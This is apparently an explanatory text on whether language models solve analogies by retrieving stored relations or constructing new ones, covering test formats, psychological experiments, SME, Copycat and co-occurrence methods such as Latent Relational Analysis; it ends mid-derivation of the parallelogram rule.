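# Can language models construct a new relation to solve an analogy, or only retrieve a stored one?

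## What is a relational analogy, and how could a language model solve one?

An analogy compares things by the way their parts connect, even when the things look nothing alike. The shortest kind has four terms and takes the form "A is to B as C is to D". Psychologists have long used such problems to measure human intelligence, and the SAT, the American college entrance exam, included them until 2005. Researchers now give them to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to find out whether a system that learned from text can reason about relations or only repeats connections found in that text.

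An easy example is Paris:France::Tokyo:?, which reads "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?" The answer is Japan, and many texts mention both that Paris is the capital of France and that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. A harder example is tailor:wardrobe::potter:?, where a good answer is "cupboard". A tailor makes clothes, which people keep in a wardrobe, and a potter makes dishes, which people keep in a cupboard. Few texts mention potters and cupboards together, and English has no single word for the relation "makes what people keep in". A solver has to assemble that relation from ordinary facts about tailors, clothes and wardrobes, and then apply it to the potter.

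The harder problem is more interesting because word association is less likely to explain a correct answer. A program that had only stored which words appear together could complete the first problem without using Paris or France, since "Japan" often appears near "Tokyo". It would probably complete the second with "clay", "wheel" or "kiln", which are associated with potters but have nothing to do with tailors and wardrobes. Even "cupboard" would not prove that the program had used the relation, because loose associations from potter to pottery to kitchen could also lead to that answer.

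### Sharing features and sharing a relation

Psychologists distinguish attributes from relations, and Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006) brought their definitions into computer science. An attribute belongs to one thing, as in "X is red", while a relation connects two or more things, as in "X collides with Y" or "X is larger than Y". The distinction depends on context, since "X is large" looks like an attribute but can also express a relation between X and some standard of size.

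Dog and wolf are similar because they share features. The pairs dog:bark and cat:meow are similar in a different way, because each links an animal to the sound it makes. This second kind of similarity holds only between pairs of words, and two pairs form an analogy when their relations are highly similar.

The things compared in an analogy sometimes share features as well as relations. In mason:stone::carpenter:wood, both workers are craftsmen and both materials are used in buildings, so Turney counts it as a near analogy. The relations in traffic:street::water:riverbed match just as closely, since traffic flows over a street and water over a riverbed, but it is a far analogy because traffic and water share almost no features. The best-known far analogy comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, whose 1983 theory of analogy Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas summarise in *Modelling Analogies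 and Analogical Reasoning* (2025). An electron and a planet differ in size and in almost everything else, but in the textbook picture of the atom the electron orbits the nucleus as the planet orbits the sun. Gentner used "literal similarity" for systems that share both features and relations, "mere appearance" for those that share only features, and "analogy" for those that share mainly relations. These categories differ by degree.

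The distinction matters for testing, because a solver can get some near analogies right while ignoring the relation. Turney measured how many. For each of 374 SAT questions, he scored every answer choice C:D by its word-to-word likeness to the question pair A:B:

score = ½ × (similarity of A and C + similarity of B and D)

This formula doesn't compare A with B or C with D, so it doesn't measure the relation in either pair. Turney tried six ways of measuring the similarity of two words. The best one answered 35 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five choices and 47 percent for a method that did compare relations. Shared features therefore explain a modest part of success on ordinary test questions, and far analogies are better for testing relational reasoning.

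Solving a four-term problem properly takes two steps, which *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (Kang, Wu and Lu, 2026) traces back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Given blindness:sight::poverty:?, the solver first works out that blindness is the lack of sight, then applies that relation to poverty and arrives at money. Kang and colleagues list several things that make this harder for people. One is the distance between the two pairs, so blindness:sight::deafness:? is easier because deafness belongs to the same domain as blindness. Another is abstractness, since the link between loss and grief is less definite than the factual link between Beijing and China. A third is a first pair that is less typical of its relation. For example, "hot:cool" brings opposites to mind less readily than "hot:cold" does.

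### The formats of the tests

Word analogy problems either list answer choices or leave a blank to fill in. Other formats remove some or all of the word meanings, so knowing the words helps less.

| Format | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four-term, multiple choice | mason:stone is like teacher:chalk, carpenter:wood, soldier:gun, photograph:camera or book:word? | carpenter:wood |
| Four-term, open | blindness:sight::poverty:? | money |
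| Letter string | a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| Digit matrix | first row 1 3 5; second row 2 4 6; third row 3 5 ? | 7 |
| Words to symbols | dog → X; puppy → x; cat → Y; kitten → ? | y |

Multiple choice is easier because the solver only has to recognise the best pair. With an open blank, the solver has to search a whole vocabulary, and there is often more than one reasonable answer. For example, "shelf" would also be a reasonable answer to the potter problem.

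Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell designed letter-string problems to test computer models of analogy. In the example above, the rule replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The problems get harder when the rule has to be reinterpreted. If the second string is i i j j k k l l, the solver has to treat each double letter as a unit and answer i i j j k k m m. Petersen and colleagues point out a weakness of the format, which is that a literal reading is also valid. Someone who takes the rule to be "replace the last letter with e" will answer i j k e without making a logical mistake.

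Matrix problems are based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that shows a three-by-three grid of shapes. The shapes change from cell to cell by hidden rules, and the lower right cell is empty. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the shapes with digits so that a model without vision could attempt the task. Under their rules, a digit may stay constant, a set of three digits may change order from row to row, or digits may steadily increase or decrease by one or two. In other problems, one column combines the digits of the other two.

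The last row of the table follows a design from *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024). It combines word meanings with arbitrary marks. The solver has to notice that a puppy is a young dog and that the small letter stands for the young animal, and then infer that kitten needs a small y. The words are familiar, but the connection between young animals and small letters holds only inside the problem.

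### What a language model is

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. To produce text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

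A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in a large body of text, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. To predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" or "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is Virginia Woolf", a network has to learn some arithmetic and some literary history. It also learns relations, such as the one between a book and its writer. Analogy doesn't have to be a training goal, and Musker and colleagues stress that these networks have no built-in machinery for it, unlike the older computer models that psychologists wrote to solve analogies.

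The network represents each token as an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) adjusted during training. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "difficult" and "hard", which both occur near mentions of steep hills and decisions, so a learner who knows one word can guess the meaning of the other. Some researchers think that relations also have a geometric form in this space. For an analogy of the form "A is to B as C is to D", one such proposal, the parallelogram rule, predicts that D is the word whose vector is nearest to B − A + C.

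A fixed list of numbers for each word would not be enough to follow a sentence, so the network revises these vectors over many layers. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, weighted by relevance. At the end of "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to", attention can bring in information from the first pair, but the model could also reach "Japan" from "Tokyo" alone.

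The text a user gives a model is the prompt, and the model's reply is a likely continuation of it. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the likely continuation is "Charles" and then "Darwin". A prompt can also contain examples. If it lists new:old and short:long and then gives "rich", a capable model continues with "poor" without being told to look for opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning. Kang and colleagues point out that the model's parameters don't change during in-context learning, so the model loses whatever it picked up from the examples once the prompt is gone. A four-term analogy is the smallest case of in-context learning, with A:B as the only example.

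After pretraining, developers train models on instructions and good responses to them. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers have also trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. On the potter problem, an ordinary model that replies with one word has to work out the answer within a single prediction. A reasoning model can first write that a tailor makes clothes and that clothes belong in a wardrobe, and then use those sentences as part of its own prompt. Results from models without this training may therefore be weak evidence about models that have it.

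### Two explanations of a correct answer

A model that completes an analogy correctly may have relied on memorised co-occurrence, the fact that certain words appeared near each other in its training text. That text may have contained the whole problem and its solution, for instance on an exam preparation website. It may have contained the pair C:D many times, like Tokyo and Japan, or the model may have learned only that D tends to go with C. None of these routes requires the first half of the analogy. Alternatively, the model may have reasoned over relations, forming some representation of how A relates to B, separate from the particular words, and applying it to C.

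A model could also apply a stored relation to a new case. For example, it could learn "capital of" from thousands of sentences and then apply it correctly to a city it has rarely encountered. The following chapters therefore use "relation retrieval" when the solver relies on a stored relation or pair, and "relation construction" when it has to build the relation from the information at hand.

Webb and colleagues started the current dispute in 2022 when they argued that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without any training on them. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell countered that this ability was less robust and less general than the human one. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that many of the test problems were old and widely published, so the model could have seen them before. Claire Stevenson and colleagues suspected that models sometimes ignore A and B and pick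 a word that goes with C. Musker and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that the best models show one way analogy could arise from general learning, but probably not the way it arises in people. In late 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi still described the question as open in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*.

Some evidence counts against plain copying. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave 846 open four-term problems to six models and compared their answers with people's. Most of the distinct answers (58.9 percent) came only from models. For beggar:poverty::child:?, for example, the models' favourite was "innocence". Liu and colleagues infer that copying from the training text is unlikely. This seems right if copying means reproducing a whole problem with its solution,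 but the result is weaker evidence against association. There were only about 31 human answers per problem, and "child" and "innocence" appear together often enough in English that a model could have arrived at the word from "child" alone.

Accuracy on familiar problems cannot decide between the explanations, because both predict "Japan". Their predictions differ on unfamiliar problems. According to Long and colleagues, a model with only surface statistics should fail when a familiar operation appears in an unfamiliar setting, while a model that has learned the operation should not. In practice it is hard to be sure that a setting is unfamiliar. GPT-3 was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, and later models on many times that amount, including a great many worked analogies. Failures are also ambiguous, because a new setting usually adds other demands. A model that gives the wrong answer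 in a shuffled alphabet may have missed the relation, or it may have found the relation and then lost its place in the list of letters.

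## What is the difference between retrieving a relation and constructing one?

Most solvers can answer Paris:France::Tokyo:? by retrieving a relation they already know, but tailor:wardrobe::potter:? requires them to construct one that they have probably never met as a single idea.

*Relation retrieval* means solving an analogy with a relation, or a related pair of words, that the solver stored during training. *Relation construction* means solving one with a relation that the solver had not stored as such and had to build from the words, rules or examples at hand. "Training" here covers everything a person learned before seeing the problem, or a language model's pretraining and any later training by its developers, but not the prompt.

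Both definitions depend on the solver's history as well as on the problem. A reader who once saw the tailor problem and its answer in a puzzle book can retrieve a relation that another reader has to construct. The words "as such" matter too, because a solver may have stored "makes" and "is kept in" separately and still have to build the relation that joins them. A stored relation may be a label, a link between two concepts or a setting of a network's parameters, as long as the solver could use it before seeing the problem.

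A constructed relation can lead to a wrong answer. Someone who reads tailor:wardrobe as "a worker and a large thing indoors" has constructed a relation, but may wrongly answer "kiln". Retrieval is often the better method when the relation is familiar.

### Five degrees of novelty

Analogies differ in how much of the relation training could have supplied. Five steps cover the range.

| Degree | What the solver has to go on | Example |
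|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pair and its relation are both common in text | Paris:France::Tokyo:Japan |
| 2 | A known relation holds between words that rarely or never occur together | elephant:mouse::piano:acorn |
| 3 | The solver has to chain two known relations | tailor:wardrobe::potter:cupboard |
| 4 | The prompt defines the relation | in an alphabet that begins x l k w b f, x:l::w:b |
| 5 | The relation has no name, and the solver has to infer it from examples | river:7, tea:5, garden:8, moon:6 |

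Degree 1 ranges from pairs that appear in thousands of documents to pairs that appear in only a handful. Crispin:shoemakers::Eligius:goldsmiths is one of the rare ones. Each saint is the patron of a trade, but few texts mention it. A solver who fails on this problem may never have learned the fact, so the failure doesn't show whether the solver can construct relations.

In degree 2, the solver applies a known relation to a new pair. For example, "larger than" is a familiar relation, but hardly anyone has written a sentence comparing a piano with an acorn. The solver has to know the rough size of each and work out that the relation holds. This takes more than copying a stored pair, but the relation itself still comes from memory, so degree 2 counts as retrieval.

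Construction begins at degree 3, where the solver has to join the links in a chain of relations. If a language has a single word for the whole chain, the problem becomes degree 1. For example, "uncle" means "brother of a parent", so a child who has learned the word no longer has to join "brother of" to "parent of".

In degree 4 the prompt states the rule. "Next in the list" is a familiar idea, but the solver could not have learned from earlier text that b follows w, because that order exists only in the problem. Degree 5 also leaves out the rule, so in the example the solver has to discover from the pairs that each number is the count of letters in the word plus two.

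A single pair is seldom enough to determine which relation is meant. Popov, Pavlova and Hristova point out in *The Internal Structure of Semantic Relations* that airplane:pilot fits both "is driven by" and a spatial relation, since the pilot is inside the airplane. Adding horse:rider rules out the spatial relation. Similarly, river:7 alone would fit many rules, so a fair problem of degree 5 needs several examples.

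The steps are not ordered by difficulty. Many people would find the shuffled alphabet easier than the patron saints, because the alphabet is given in the problem, while they would have to recall the saints.

### Does memory hold relations at all?

A relation can be retrieved only if it is already stored in memory, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether memory contains relations. In 1974, Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips proposed that a concept is a set of features. On their account, a person judges whether a robin is a bird by comparing the features of robins with those of birds, and needs no stored link between the two. In 1975, Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus instead described memory as a network of linked concepts, in which thinking of one concept activates its neighbours.

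Popov and colleagues group the two theories together because in both, a relation belongs to the concepts it connects. In most models of analogy, by contrast, a relation such as "works in" exists in memory independently of doctors and hospitals or any other particular pair.

In the 1980s, Roger Chaffin and Douglas Herrmann argued that relations are themselves concepts, each made up of simpler relation elements. This helps explain why a part of a part is not always part of the whole. A finger is part of a violinist and a violinist is part of an orchestra, but nobody would call the finger part of the orchestra. If the two uses of "part of" combine different elements, the relation need not carry over from the finger to the orchestra.

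If relations are concepts, some pairs should be better examples of a relation than others, as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Popov and colleagues found this pattern. They showed 79 people two pairs for each of 58 relations, such as nurse:hospital and waiter:restaurant, and asked for more pairs of the same kind. A separate group then judged analogies that used some of the pairs. The second group recognised a pair as analogous faster when more people had produced it (a correlation of −0.49 with response time).

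### Relational luring

In 2017, Popov, Hristova and Anders looked for stored relations with a memory experiment instead of a reasoning task. Participants saw a long sequence of word pairs and judged whether each pair was old, new, or a recombination of words from earlier pairs. In the example from *The Relational Luring Effect*, people who had studied floor:carpet were more likely to believe, wrongly, that they had also studied table:cloth, though they had seen those two words only in separate pairs. Even when they answered correctly, they took longer.

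Popov and Hristova called the effect *relational luring*. It grew linearly as people saw more examples of the same relation, from none to four. They propose that each example strengthens one shared memory of "is covered by", which makes a new pair with the same relation feel familiar. For this to happen, the relation would have to be stored in memory separately from the pairs. However, in a simpler version of the task with separate study and test phases, people were reliably slower on the lures, but the difference in false recognitions was not statistically reliable.

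Ichien, Alfred and colleagues (2023), in *Relational and lexical similarity in analogical reasoning and recognition memory*, repeated the experiment and then asked whether relations were needed to explain the result. In their better-controlled version, a participant might first see atom:nucleus, planet:cork and bottle:core, and judge whether the words in each pair were related. The later memory test included two new pairs, planet:core, which has the same relation as atom:nucleus, and bottle:cork, which doesn't. The 98 participants wrongly recognised 17 percent of pairs like planet:core and 14 percent of pairs like bottle:cork, a real but small effect. In an earlier version with the same kind of judgement, the rates were 33 and 21 percent, but words more often kept their positions in the pairs that shared a studied relation, which probably inflated the difference.

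Ichien and colleagues then simulated the participants with a standard model of recognition memory. The model compares a test pair with every pair studied earlier:

familiarity = sum, over all studied pairs, of e^(−c × distance)

chance of answering "old" = familiarity ÷ (familiarity + k)

The parameter c sets how sharply familiarity falls as two pairs become less alike, and k sets how much familiarity an "old" response requires. Ichien and colleagues measured the distance between pairs in two ways. The first used only embeddings of single words, averaging the distance between the pairs' first words and the distance between their second words, much as Turney's word-by-word score did on the SAT questions. The second represented each pair by 270 numbers, each giving the probability that the pair is an example of a particular relation. A separate program had learned those 270 relations from labelled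 examples.

Both measures reproduced relational luring. Words that play the same part in a relation tend to resemble each other, so a memory that stores no relations can still confuse pairs that share one. For example, atom is more like planet than like bottle, and nucleus is more like core than like cork. With the best-fitting settings, the word-by-word version matched the data slightly better in two of the three sets of results, one of which came from the 2017 study. The relational version did better when Ichien and colleagues averaged over a wide range of settings, so they judged it the more probable account. The advantage is modest, and Ichien, Alfred and colleagues (2022) had left the question open in an earlier report, *Relation Representations in Analogical Reasoning and Recognition Memory*.

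A result from Popov and colleagues counts against the single-word explanation of luring. They asked people to rank word pairs separately by the similarity of their relations, of the roles the words play, and of the word meanings. Similarity of relations predicted the strength of luring, but similarity of roles did not. It therefore remains plausible that relations are stored explicitly, but luring alone does not establish this.

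The two measures differed much more clearly on analogies. Participants in the first experiment also judged whether problems such as fin:shark::wing:butterfly were valid, and were right 76 percent of the time. The relational measure scored 75 percent and the word-by-word measure 59 percent. Accepting every problem as valid would have scored 54 percent, nearly as high as the word-by-word measure. In the 2022 report, averaging the two measures gave 65 percent, which was worse than using the relational measure alone.

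Word similarity alone can therefore produce an effect that looks relational, so a test of analogy has to rule out that explanation. The experiments don't settle how relations are stored, but the definitions of retrieval and construction don't depend on this. If people compute "is a kind of" from features whenever they need it, they are still using a routine they learned before they saw the problem, and that counts as retrieval.

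### Comparing relations and building them

Computer models of analogy have differed on a similar question, whether a program should be given its relations ready-made. Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory treats analogy as a comparison between two descriptions. The program based on it, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), takes two lists of statements as input. The list for the solar system might include "the sun attracts the planet", "the planet revolves around the sun" and "the attraction causes the revolving".

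Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, explain how SME compares two such lists. It starts by pairing statements that have the same relation, such as "attracts" in one list with "attracts" in the other. It then discards inconsistent pairings. Each item may correspond to only one item in the other list, and if two statements correspond, the things they mention must correspond too. SME merges the remaining pairings into a few interpretations and favours those in which many relations are connected. Finally, it fills gaps. If the list for the atom mentions attraction and revolving but not the causal link, SME proposes that link as a guess about the atom.

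SME can find a relation that two situations share, but only if it is already in both lists. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) thought that this left out the main difficulty. A large part of seeing the analogy is deciding that attraction matters in the solar system and that the colour of the planets doesn't, and the researchers who wrote the lists had already done this. Chalmers and colleagues called this work high-level perception, which means making sense of complex data at an abstract level. They argued that it cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, so a modeller could not defend SME by assuming that another module would write the lists.

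Copycat, Mitchell and Hofstadter's program for solving letter-string problems, builds its descriptions as it goes. *The Right Concept at the Right Time* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1990) illustrates this with a problem that has a hidden pattern. If abc changes to abd, what should mrrjjj change to? Most people replace the last group of letters with the next letter and answer mrrkkk. That answer ignores the alphabetical order of a, b and c, which m, r and j don't share. But the lengths of the groups run 1, 2, 3. Applying the change to the lengths turns the 3 into a 4, which gives mrrjjjj.

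Copycat receives only the raw letters, with no groups or relations marked. Many small procedures look for patterns, partly at random, and propose groups and correspondences. The program also has a network of concepts, the Slipnet, whose links affect which concepts it uses. "Length" has only a weak link to "group", so the program usually ignores length. Once it has built the groups rr and jjj, it becomes more likely to look for groups elsewhere, and length sometimes becomes relevant.

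Mitchell and Hofstadter ran the program about 650 times on this problem. It gave nine different answers, most often the obvious one, mrrkkk. They also recorded a final "temperature" for each run, which is low when the program has found a coherent reading of the problem. The average was 42 for mrrkkk and 14 for the deeper answer, mrrjjjj.

Forbus and colleagues replied that Copycat also depends on choices its designers made by hand, and counted 26 kinds of relation, 24 kinds of procedure and 41 permitted substitutions. The Slipnet fixes in advance which concepts may replace one another and how easily. Suppose "abc" changes to "abd", and the problem is to change "Mercury, Venus, Earth" in the same way, choosing between "Mercury, Venus, Mars" and "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter". SME could pick Mars if its two lists gave the order of the letters in the alphabet and of the planets by distance from the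 sun. Copycat would need someone to have linked "earlier in the alphabet" to "closer to the sun" beforehand.

They also disputed that perception and comparison are inseparable. The lungs and the circulation of the blood depend on each other, but physiologists study them separately. A program can likewise alternate between building descriptions and comparing them. Their example was Brian Falkenhainer's PHINEAS, which uses SME as one component.

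PHINEAS was given a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water, but it had no theory of heat. It searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found liquid flowing between containers until the pressures were equal. SME matched pressure with temperature, and PHINEAS copied the explanation of liquid flow across to create a new process, PROCESS-1, which a person would call heat flow. The new process still lacked some details, such as the path along which the heat travels. PHINEAS inferred from background knowledge that the immersed brick touches the water and that contact can serve as a connection. It then simulated the process to check that it explained the original temperatures. The descriptions in this example contained 88 relational statements, compared with 15 in a typical Copycat problem.

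PHINEAS is a counterexample to the claim that a program with a separate comparison module cannot build its own descriptions. The complaint about hand-coding still partly applies, because people supplied its background knowledge and the vocabulary in which it wrote the new process. Copycat, which works in a smaller domain, has the same weakness. Its designers gave it "length" and "next in order", and it combined them into "next length". Forbus and colleagues accepted that the complaint about thin, hand-written descriptions was fair for some of SME's examples.

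### Re-representation

In structure-mapping, a solver can produce a relation that wasn't in the original descriptions. Suppose one description is that Fred is louder than Gina, and another is that Bruno is bigger than Peewee. SME finds no match because "louder" and "bigger" are different relations. But the solver can break each relation into parts, rewriting the statements as "Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's loudness" and "Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's size". Both now contain "greater than", and loudness corresponds to size. Forbus and colleagues call this *re-representation*.

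Children seem to learn to retrieve relations that they once had to construct. Laura Kotovsky and Gentner showed four-year-olds a pattern such as black-grey-black and asked whether it went with big-little-big or with big-big-little. At first the children chose at random. They began to see the match after much practice within each kind of pattern, or after learning words for higher-order patterns such as symmetry.

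Comparison can change how people see a single drawing. Medin and colleagues (1993), whose study Forbus and colleagues describe, showed people a figure with an ambiguous bump on its hand. People who compared it with a three-pronged figure listed three prongs as a shared feature, while those who compared it with a four-pronged figure listed four. This partly supports Chalmers and colleagues, since what people see depends on the comparison they are making. It also supports the reply, because a process that alternates between looking and comparing would give the same result.

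### Does every new relation consist of old parts?

One objection to all of these examples is that construction may be only the retrieval of smaller pieces, in which case the two don't differ. "Makes what people keep in" consists of "makes" and "keeps in". PHINEAS based its account of heat flow on liquid flow, and Copycat combined two concepts that it already had. Ichien and colleagues describe any pair of words by its resemblance to 270 learned relations. If Chaffin and Herrmann are right, even familiar relations consist of simpler elements.

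The premise is probably true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The definition of construction requires only that the solver had not stored the relation as such, so the relation can be made from stored parts. Similarly, writing a new sentence differs from reciting one, even though nearly every new sentence consists of old words.

If a model retrieves the whole connection between tailors and wardrobes, its success should depend on how often its training text connected the two. If it constructs the connection, its success should depend on how well it knows each link, that tailors make clothes and that people keep clothes in wardrobes. A researcher could distinguish retrieval from construction by varying one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

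The objection is stronger if a network represents relations as points in a space. A new relation may then be a point near several stored ones, and no exact distance separates retrieval from construction. The border is least clear for degree 3, because training supplied every fact the solver needs. The network may also have learned a shortcut between the two ends of a chain that no single text stated.

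The objection is much weaker at degrees 4 and 5. In the alphabet that begins x l k w b f, no mixture of stored relations contains the information that b follows w, so the solver has to take it from the prompt. This suggests a more useful way to distinguish retrieval from construction, by asking where the information that determines the answer came from. In degrees 1 and 2, the relation came from training. In degree 3, the parts came from training but their combination did not. In degrees 4 and 5, the problem supplied information that could not have come from training.

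### Three conditions for evidence of construction

Since a correct answer can come from association or retrieval, a test result counts as evidence of relation construction only under three conditions:

1. The answer is not simply the nearest associate of C.
2. The relation, or at least the pair, is absent from the training text.
3. Changing A:B changes the answer to match.

The first condition guards against choosing a word only because it is associated with C. A researcher can check it by giving the model "potter" alone and recording which words it produces. If "cupboard" ranks near the top, the tailor problem is a poor test for that model. Weak associations, such as the indirect link from potter to kitchen, matter too.

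The second condition is meant to rule out retrieval, and it has a weaker and a stronger version. If only the pair is absent, as with piano and acorn, a correct answer shows that the model applied a known relation to new words, which is still degree 2. To support a claim of construction, the relation itself must be absent, which is hard to prove. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by inventing the relation, as in degrees 4 and 5, though an invented rule may still resemble one the model has seen.

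The third condition checks that the first half of the problem does any work. With "potter" kept as C, the first pair can vary:

| First pair | Relation | Good answer for "potter" |
|---|---|---|
| tailor:wardrobe | makes what people keep in | cupboard |
| tailor:cloth | works with the material | clay |
| tailor:suit | makes | bowl |

A model that always answers "clay" gets one of the three right without using the first pair. Researchers can also change the first pair but keep the relation the same, for example by replacing tailor:wardrobe with jeweller:jewellery box. "Cupboard" should remain a good answer, and a model that changes its answer may be reacting to the particular words rather than the relation between them.

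No single condition is enough. Ordinary retrieval can meet the third, because a model that has stored facts about countries will answer France:Paris::Japan:? with "Tokyo" and France:French::Japan:? with "Japanese". A lucky association can meet the second, and a memorised puzzle can meet the first. A model can also guess correctly on a problem that meets all three, so a convincing test needs many problems and a comparison with the score expected from guessing.

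## How far do word co-occurrence statistics go?

Years before large language models, researchers wrote programs that solved analogies by counting how words appear together in text. These programs could not follow a rule stated in the problem, and most had no way to join two relations into a new one. Their scores therefore give a rough idea of how many analogies a solver can get right just by retrieving stored relations.

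### Counting the phrases between two words

The words between two other words often reveal how the two are related. "Volume in quarts" suggests that a quart is a unit of volume, and "distance in miles" suggests that a mile is a unit of distance. A program that counts enough of these phrases can match quart:volume with mile:distance without a definition of a unit.

Peter Turney and Michael Littman first tried this with 64 joining terms that they chose by hand, such as "of", "for" and "to". For each pair they looked up how many web pages contained each phrase in each order, which gave 128 numbers per pair. This was the method that answered 47 percent of the 374 SAT questions. Turney then developed Latent Relational Analysis (LRA), which finds its own phrases. In outline, it works like this:

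1. **Substitutes.** For quart:volume, the program looks up ten words similar to "quart" and ten similar to "volume" in a thesaurus that another program had compiled from news text. It swaps them in one at a time and keeps the three new pairs whose words appear together most often, which here are gallon:volume, liter:volume and pumping:volume.
2. **Phrases.** It searches 50 billion words of web text for phrases of up to five words that begin with one member of a pair and end with the other, such as "volume of milk in quarts".
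3. **Patterns.** It replaces some, all or none of the words in the middle with wild cards, so this phrase yields "of * in" among others. It keeps the 4,000 patterns that occur with the most pairs.
4. **Matrix.** It builds a table with a row for each pair and a column for each pattern in each order, 8,000 columns in all. Each cell holds a count. For example, "volume in quart" occurs 10 times and "quart in volume" 4 times, ignoring word endings. The program then gives less weight to patterns that are spread evenly over all the pairs, since they reveal little about any one of them.
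5. **Compression.** A technique called singular value decomposition replaces the 8,000 columns with 300, each a weighted mixture of the old ones, and loses as little of the table as possible. About 94 percent of the original cells are zero, so two pairs with the same relation may share few exact phrases. Mixing the columns makes their likeness easier to detect.
6. **Comparison.** The program measures the angle between two rows by its cosine, which is 1 when the rows point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It also compares the substitute pairs, and averages the cosines that are at least as high as the original one.

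For quart:volume and mile:distance, the original cosine is 0.525 and the average is 0.677. The next best choice in that question, friction:heat, gets 0.428, so the program answers correctly. The last stage also corrects a mistake from the first, which chose "pumping" as a substitute for "quart". All the comparisons that use "pumping" score below the original and are dropped.

| Method | SAT questions answered correctly |
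|---|---|
| Choose the pair whose words occur together most often | 12% |
| Guess | 20% |
| Compare single words (A with C, B with D) | 35% |
| Count 128 fixed phrases | 47% |
| Latent Relational Analysis | 56% |
| College-bound students (estimate) | 57% |

LRA answered 210 of the 374 questions correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from the students' average. That average is estimated from all the verbal questions on the SAT rather than from these analogies.

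Raw frequency, in the first row of the table, does worse than guessing, apparently because the people who wrote the test chose wrong answers that would defeat this strategy. The useful information is in which phrases join the words, and no single phrase is enough. When Turney kept only the largest number for each pair, the score fell to 31 percent, and it took about 300 patterns per pair to get close to the full result. One reason is that a phrase can express several relations. For example, "Y from X" describes a cause in "sick from bacteria" and an origin in "oranges from Spain".

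### The strongest claim for co-occurrence

Turney (2008), in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*, assumed that two terms have a significant relation if and only if they tend to appear within a few words of each other in a very large corpus. He suggested a window of about five words and a corpus of about ten billion words. He also assumed that the mixture of phrases joining two terms is a reliable signature of the relation between them.

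If the strongest form of the retrieval view were true, every interesting relation between two existing words would already have left a trace in text, and a solver with a complete enough record would never have to construct one.

Turney extended Latent Relational Analysis (LRA) to larger analogies. In one problem, the program had to match seven terms about the solar system with seven about the atom, given in no particular order. It tried all 5,040 possible matchings and chose the one in which the relations among the solar system terms were most similar to those among the atom terms. Across twenty such problems, half from science and half from common metaphors, it matched 91.5 percent of the terms correctly, compared with 87.6 percent for 22 of Turney's colleagues. The best method that compared single words reached 76.8 percent.

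The result shows that phrase counts can solve far analogies, including Gentner's example of the atom, but not that they can solve new ones. Many texts state that electrons revolve around a nucleus, and the program found an average of 1,180 phrases for each pair of terms, so these problems belong to degree 1. Turney claimed only that the results lend "some support" to his assumptions.

The "only if" half of the hypothesis is weaker, and the pair piano:acorn from the previous chapter is a counterexample to it. Turney could reply that "larger than" isn't an interesting relation here, but the hypothesis then becomes hard to test, because any related pair that never co-occurs could be dismissed the same way.

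### The parallelogram rule

LRA needs a record of each pair, while the parallelogram rule needs only a vector for each word. David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed the rule in 1973 as a model of how people solve problems such as rat:pig::goat:?. It became widely known after 2013, when researchers found that it worked on word embeddings that the program word2vec had learned from text.

With made-up vectors of two numbers each, the rule is easy to follow:

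| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) |
| puppy | (3, 4) |
| cat | (6, 1) |
| kitten | (6.8, 4.2) |

We can solve dog:puppy::cat:? by subtracting dog from puppy, which gives (1, 3), the step from an adult animal to its young. Adding this step to cat gives (7, 4), and the nearest remaining word is kitten. The four points form a rough parallelogram. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, and usually no single number has an obvious meaning.

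### Why counting words can produce parallelograms

Nobody designed word embeddings to solve analogies, so the success of the rule needs an explanation. It starts from a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of each word on its own. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that programs like word2vec in effect learn a compressed version of a table whose entries are very close to the PMI of each pair of words. Multiplying the matching numbers in two words' vectors and adding up the results then gives a value close to the words' PMI.

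Now take man:woman::king:queen and any other word x. The derivation has three steps:

1. The product of x with (man − woman) equals PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman). The probability of x cancels, which leaves log [ P(x | man) ÷ P(x | woman) ], where P(x | man) is the probability of finding x near "man".
2. In the same way, the product of x with (king − queen) equals log [ P(x | king) ÷ P(x | queen) ].
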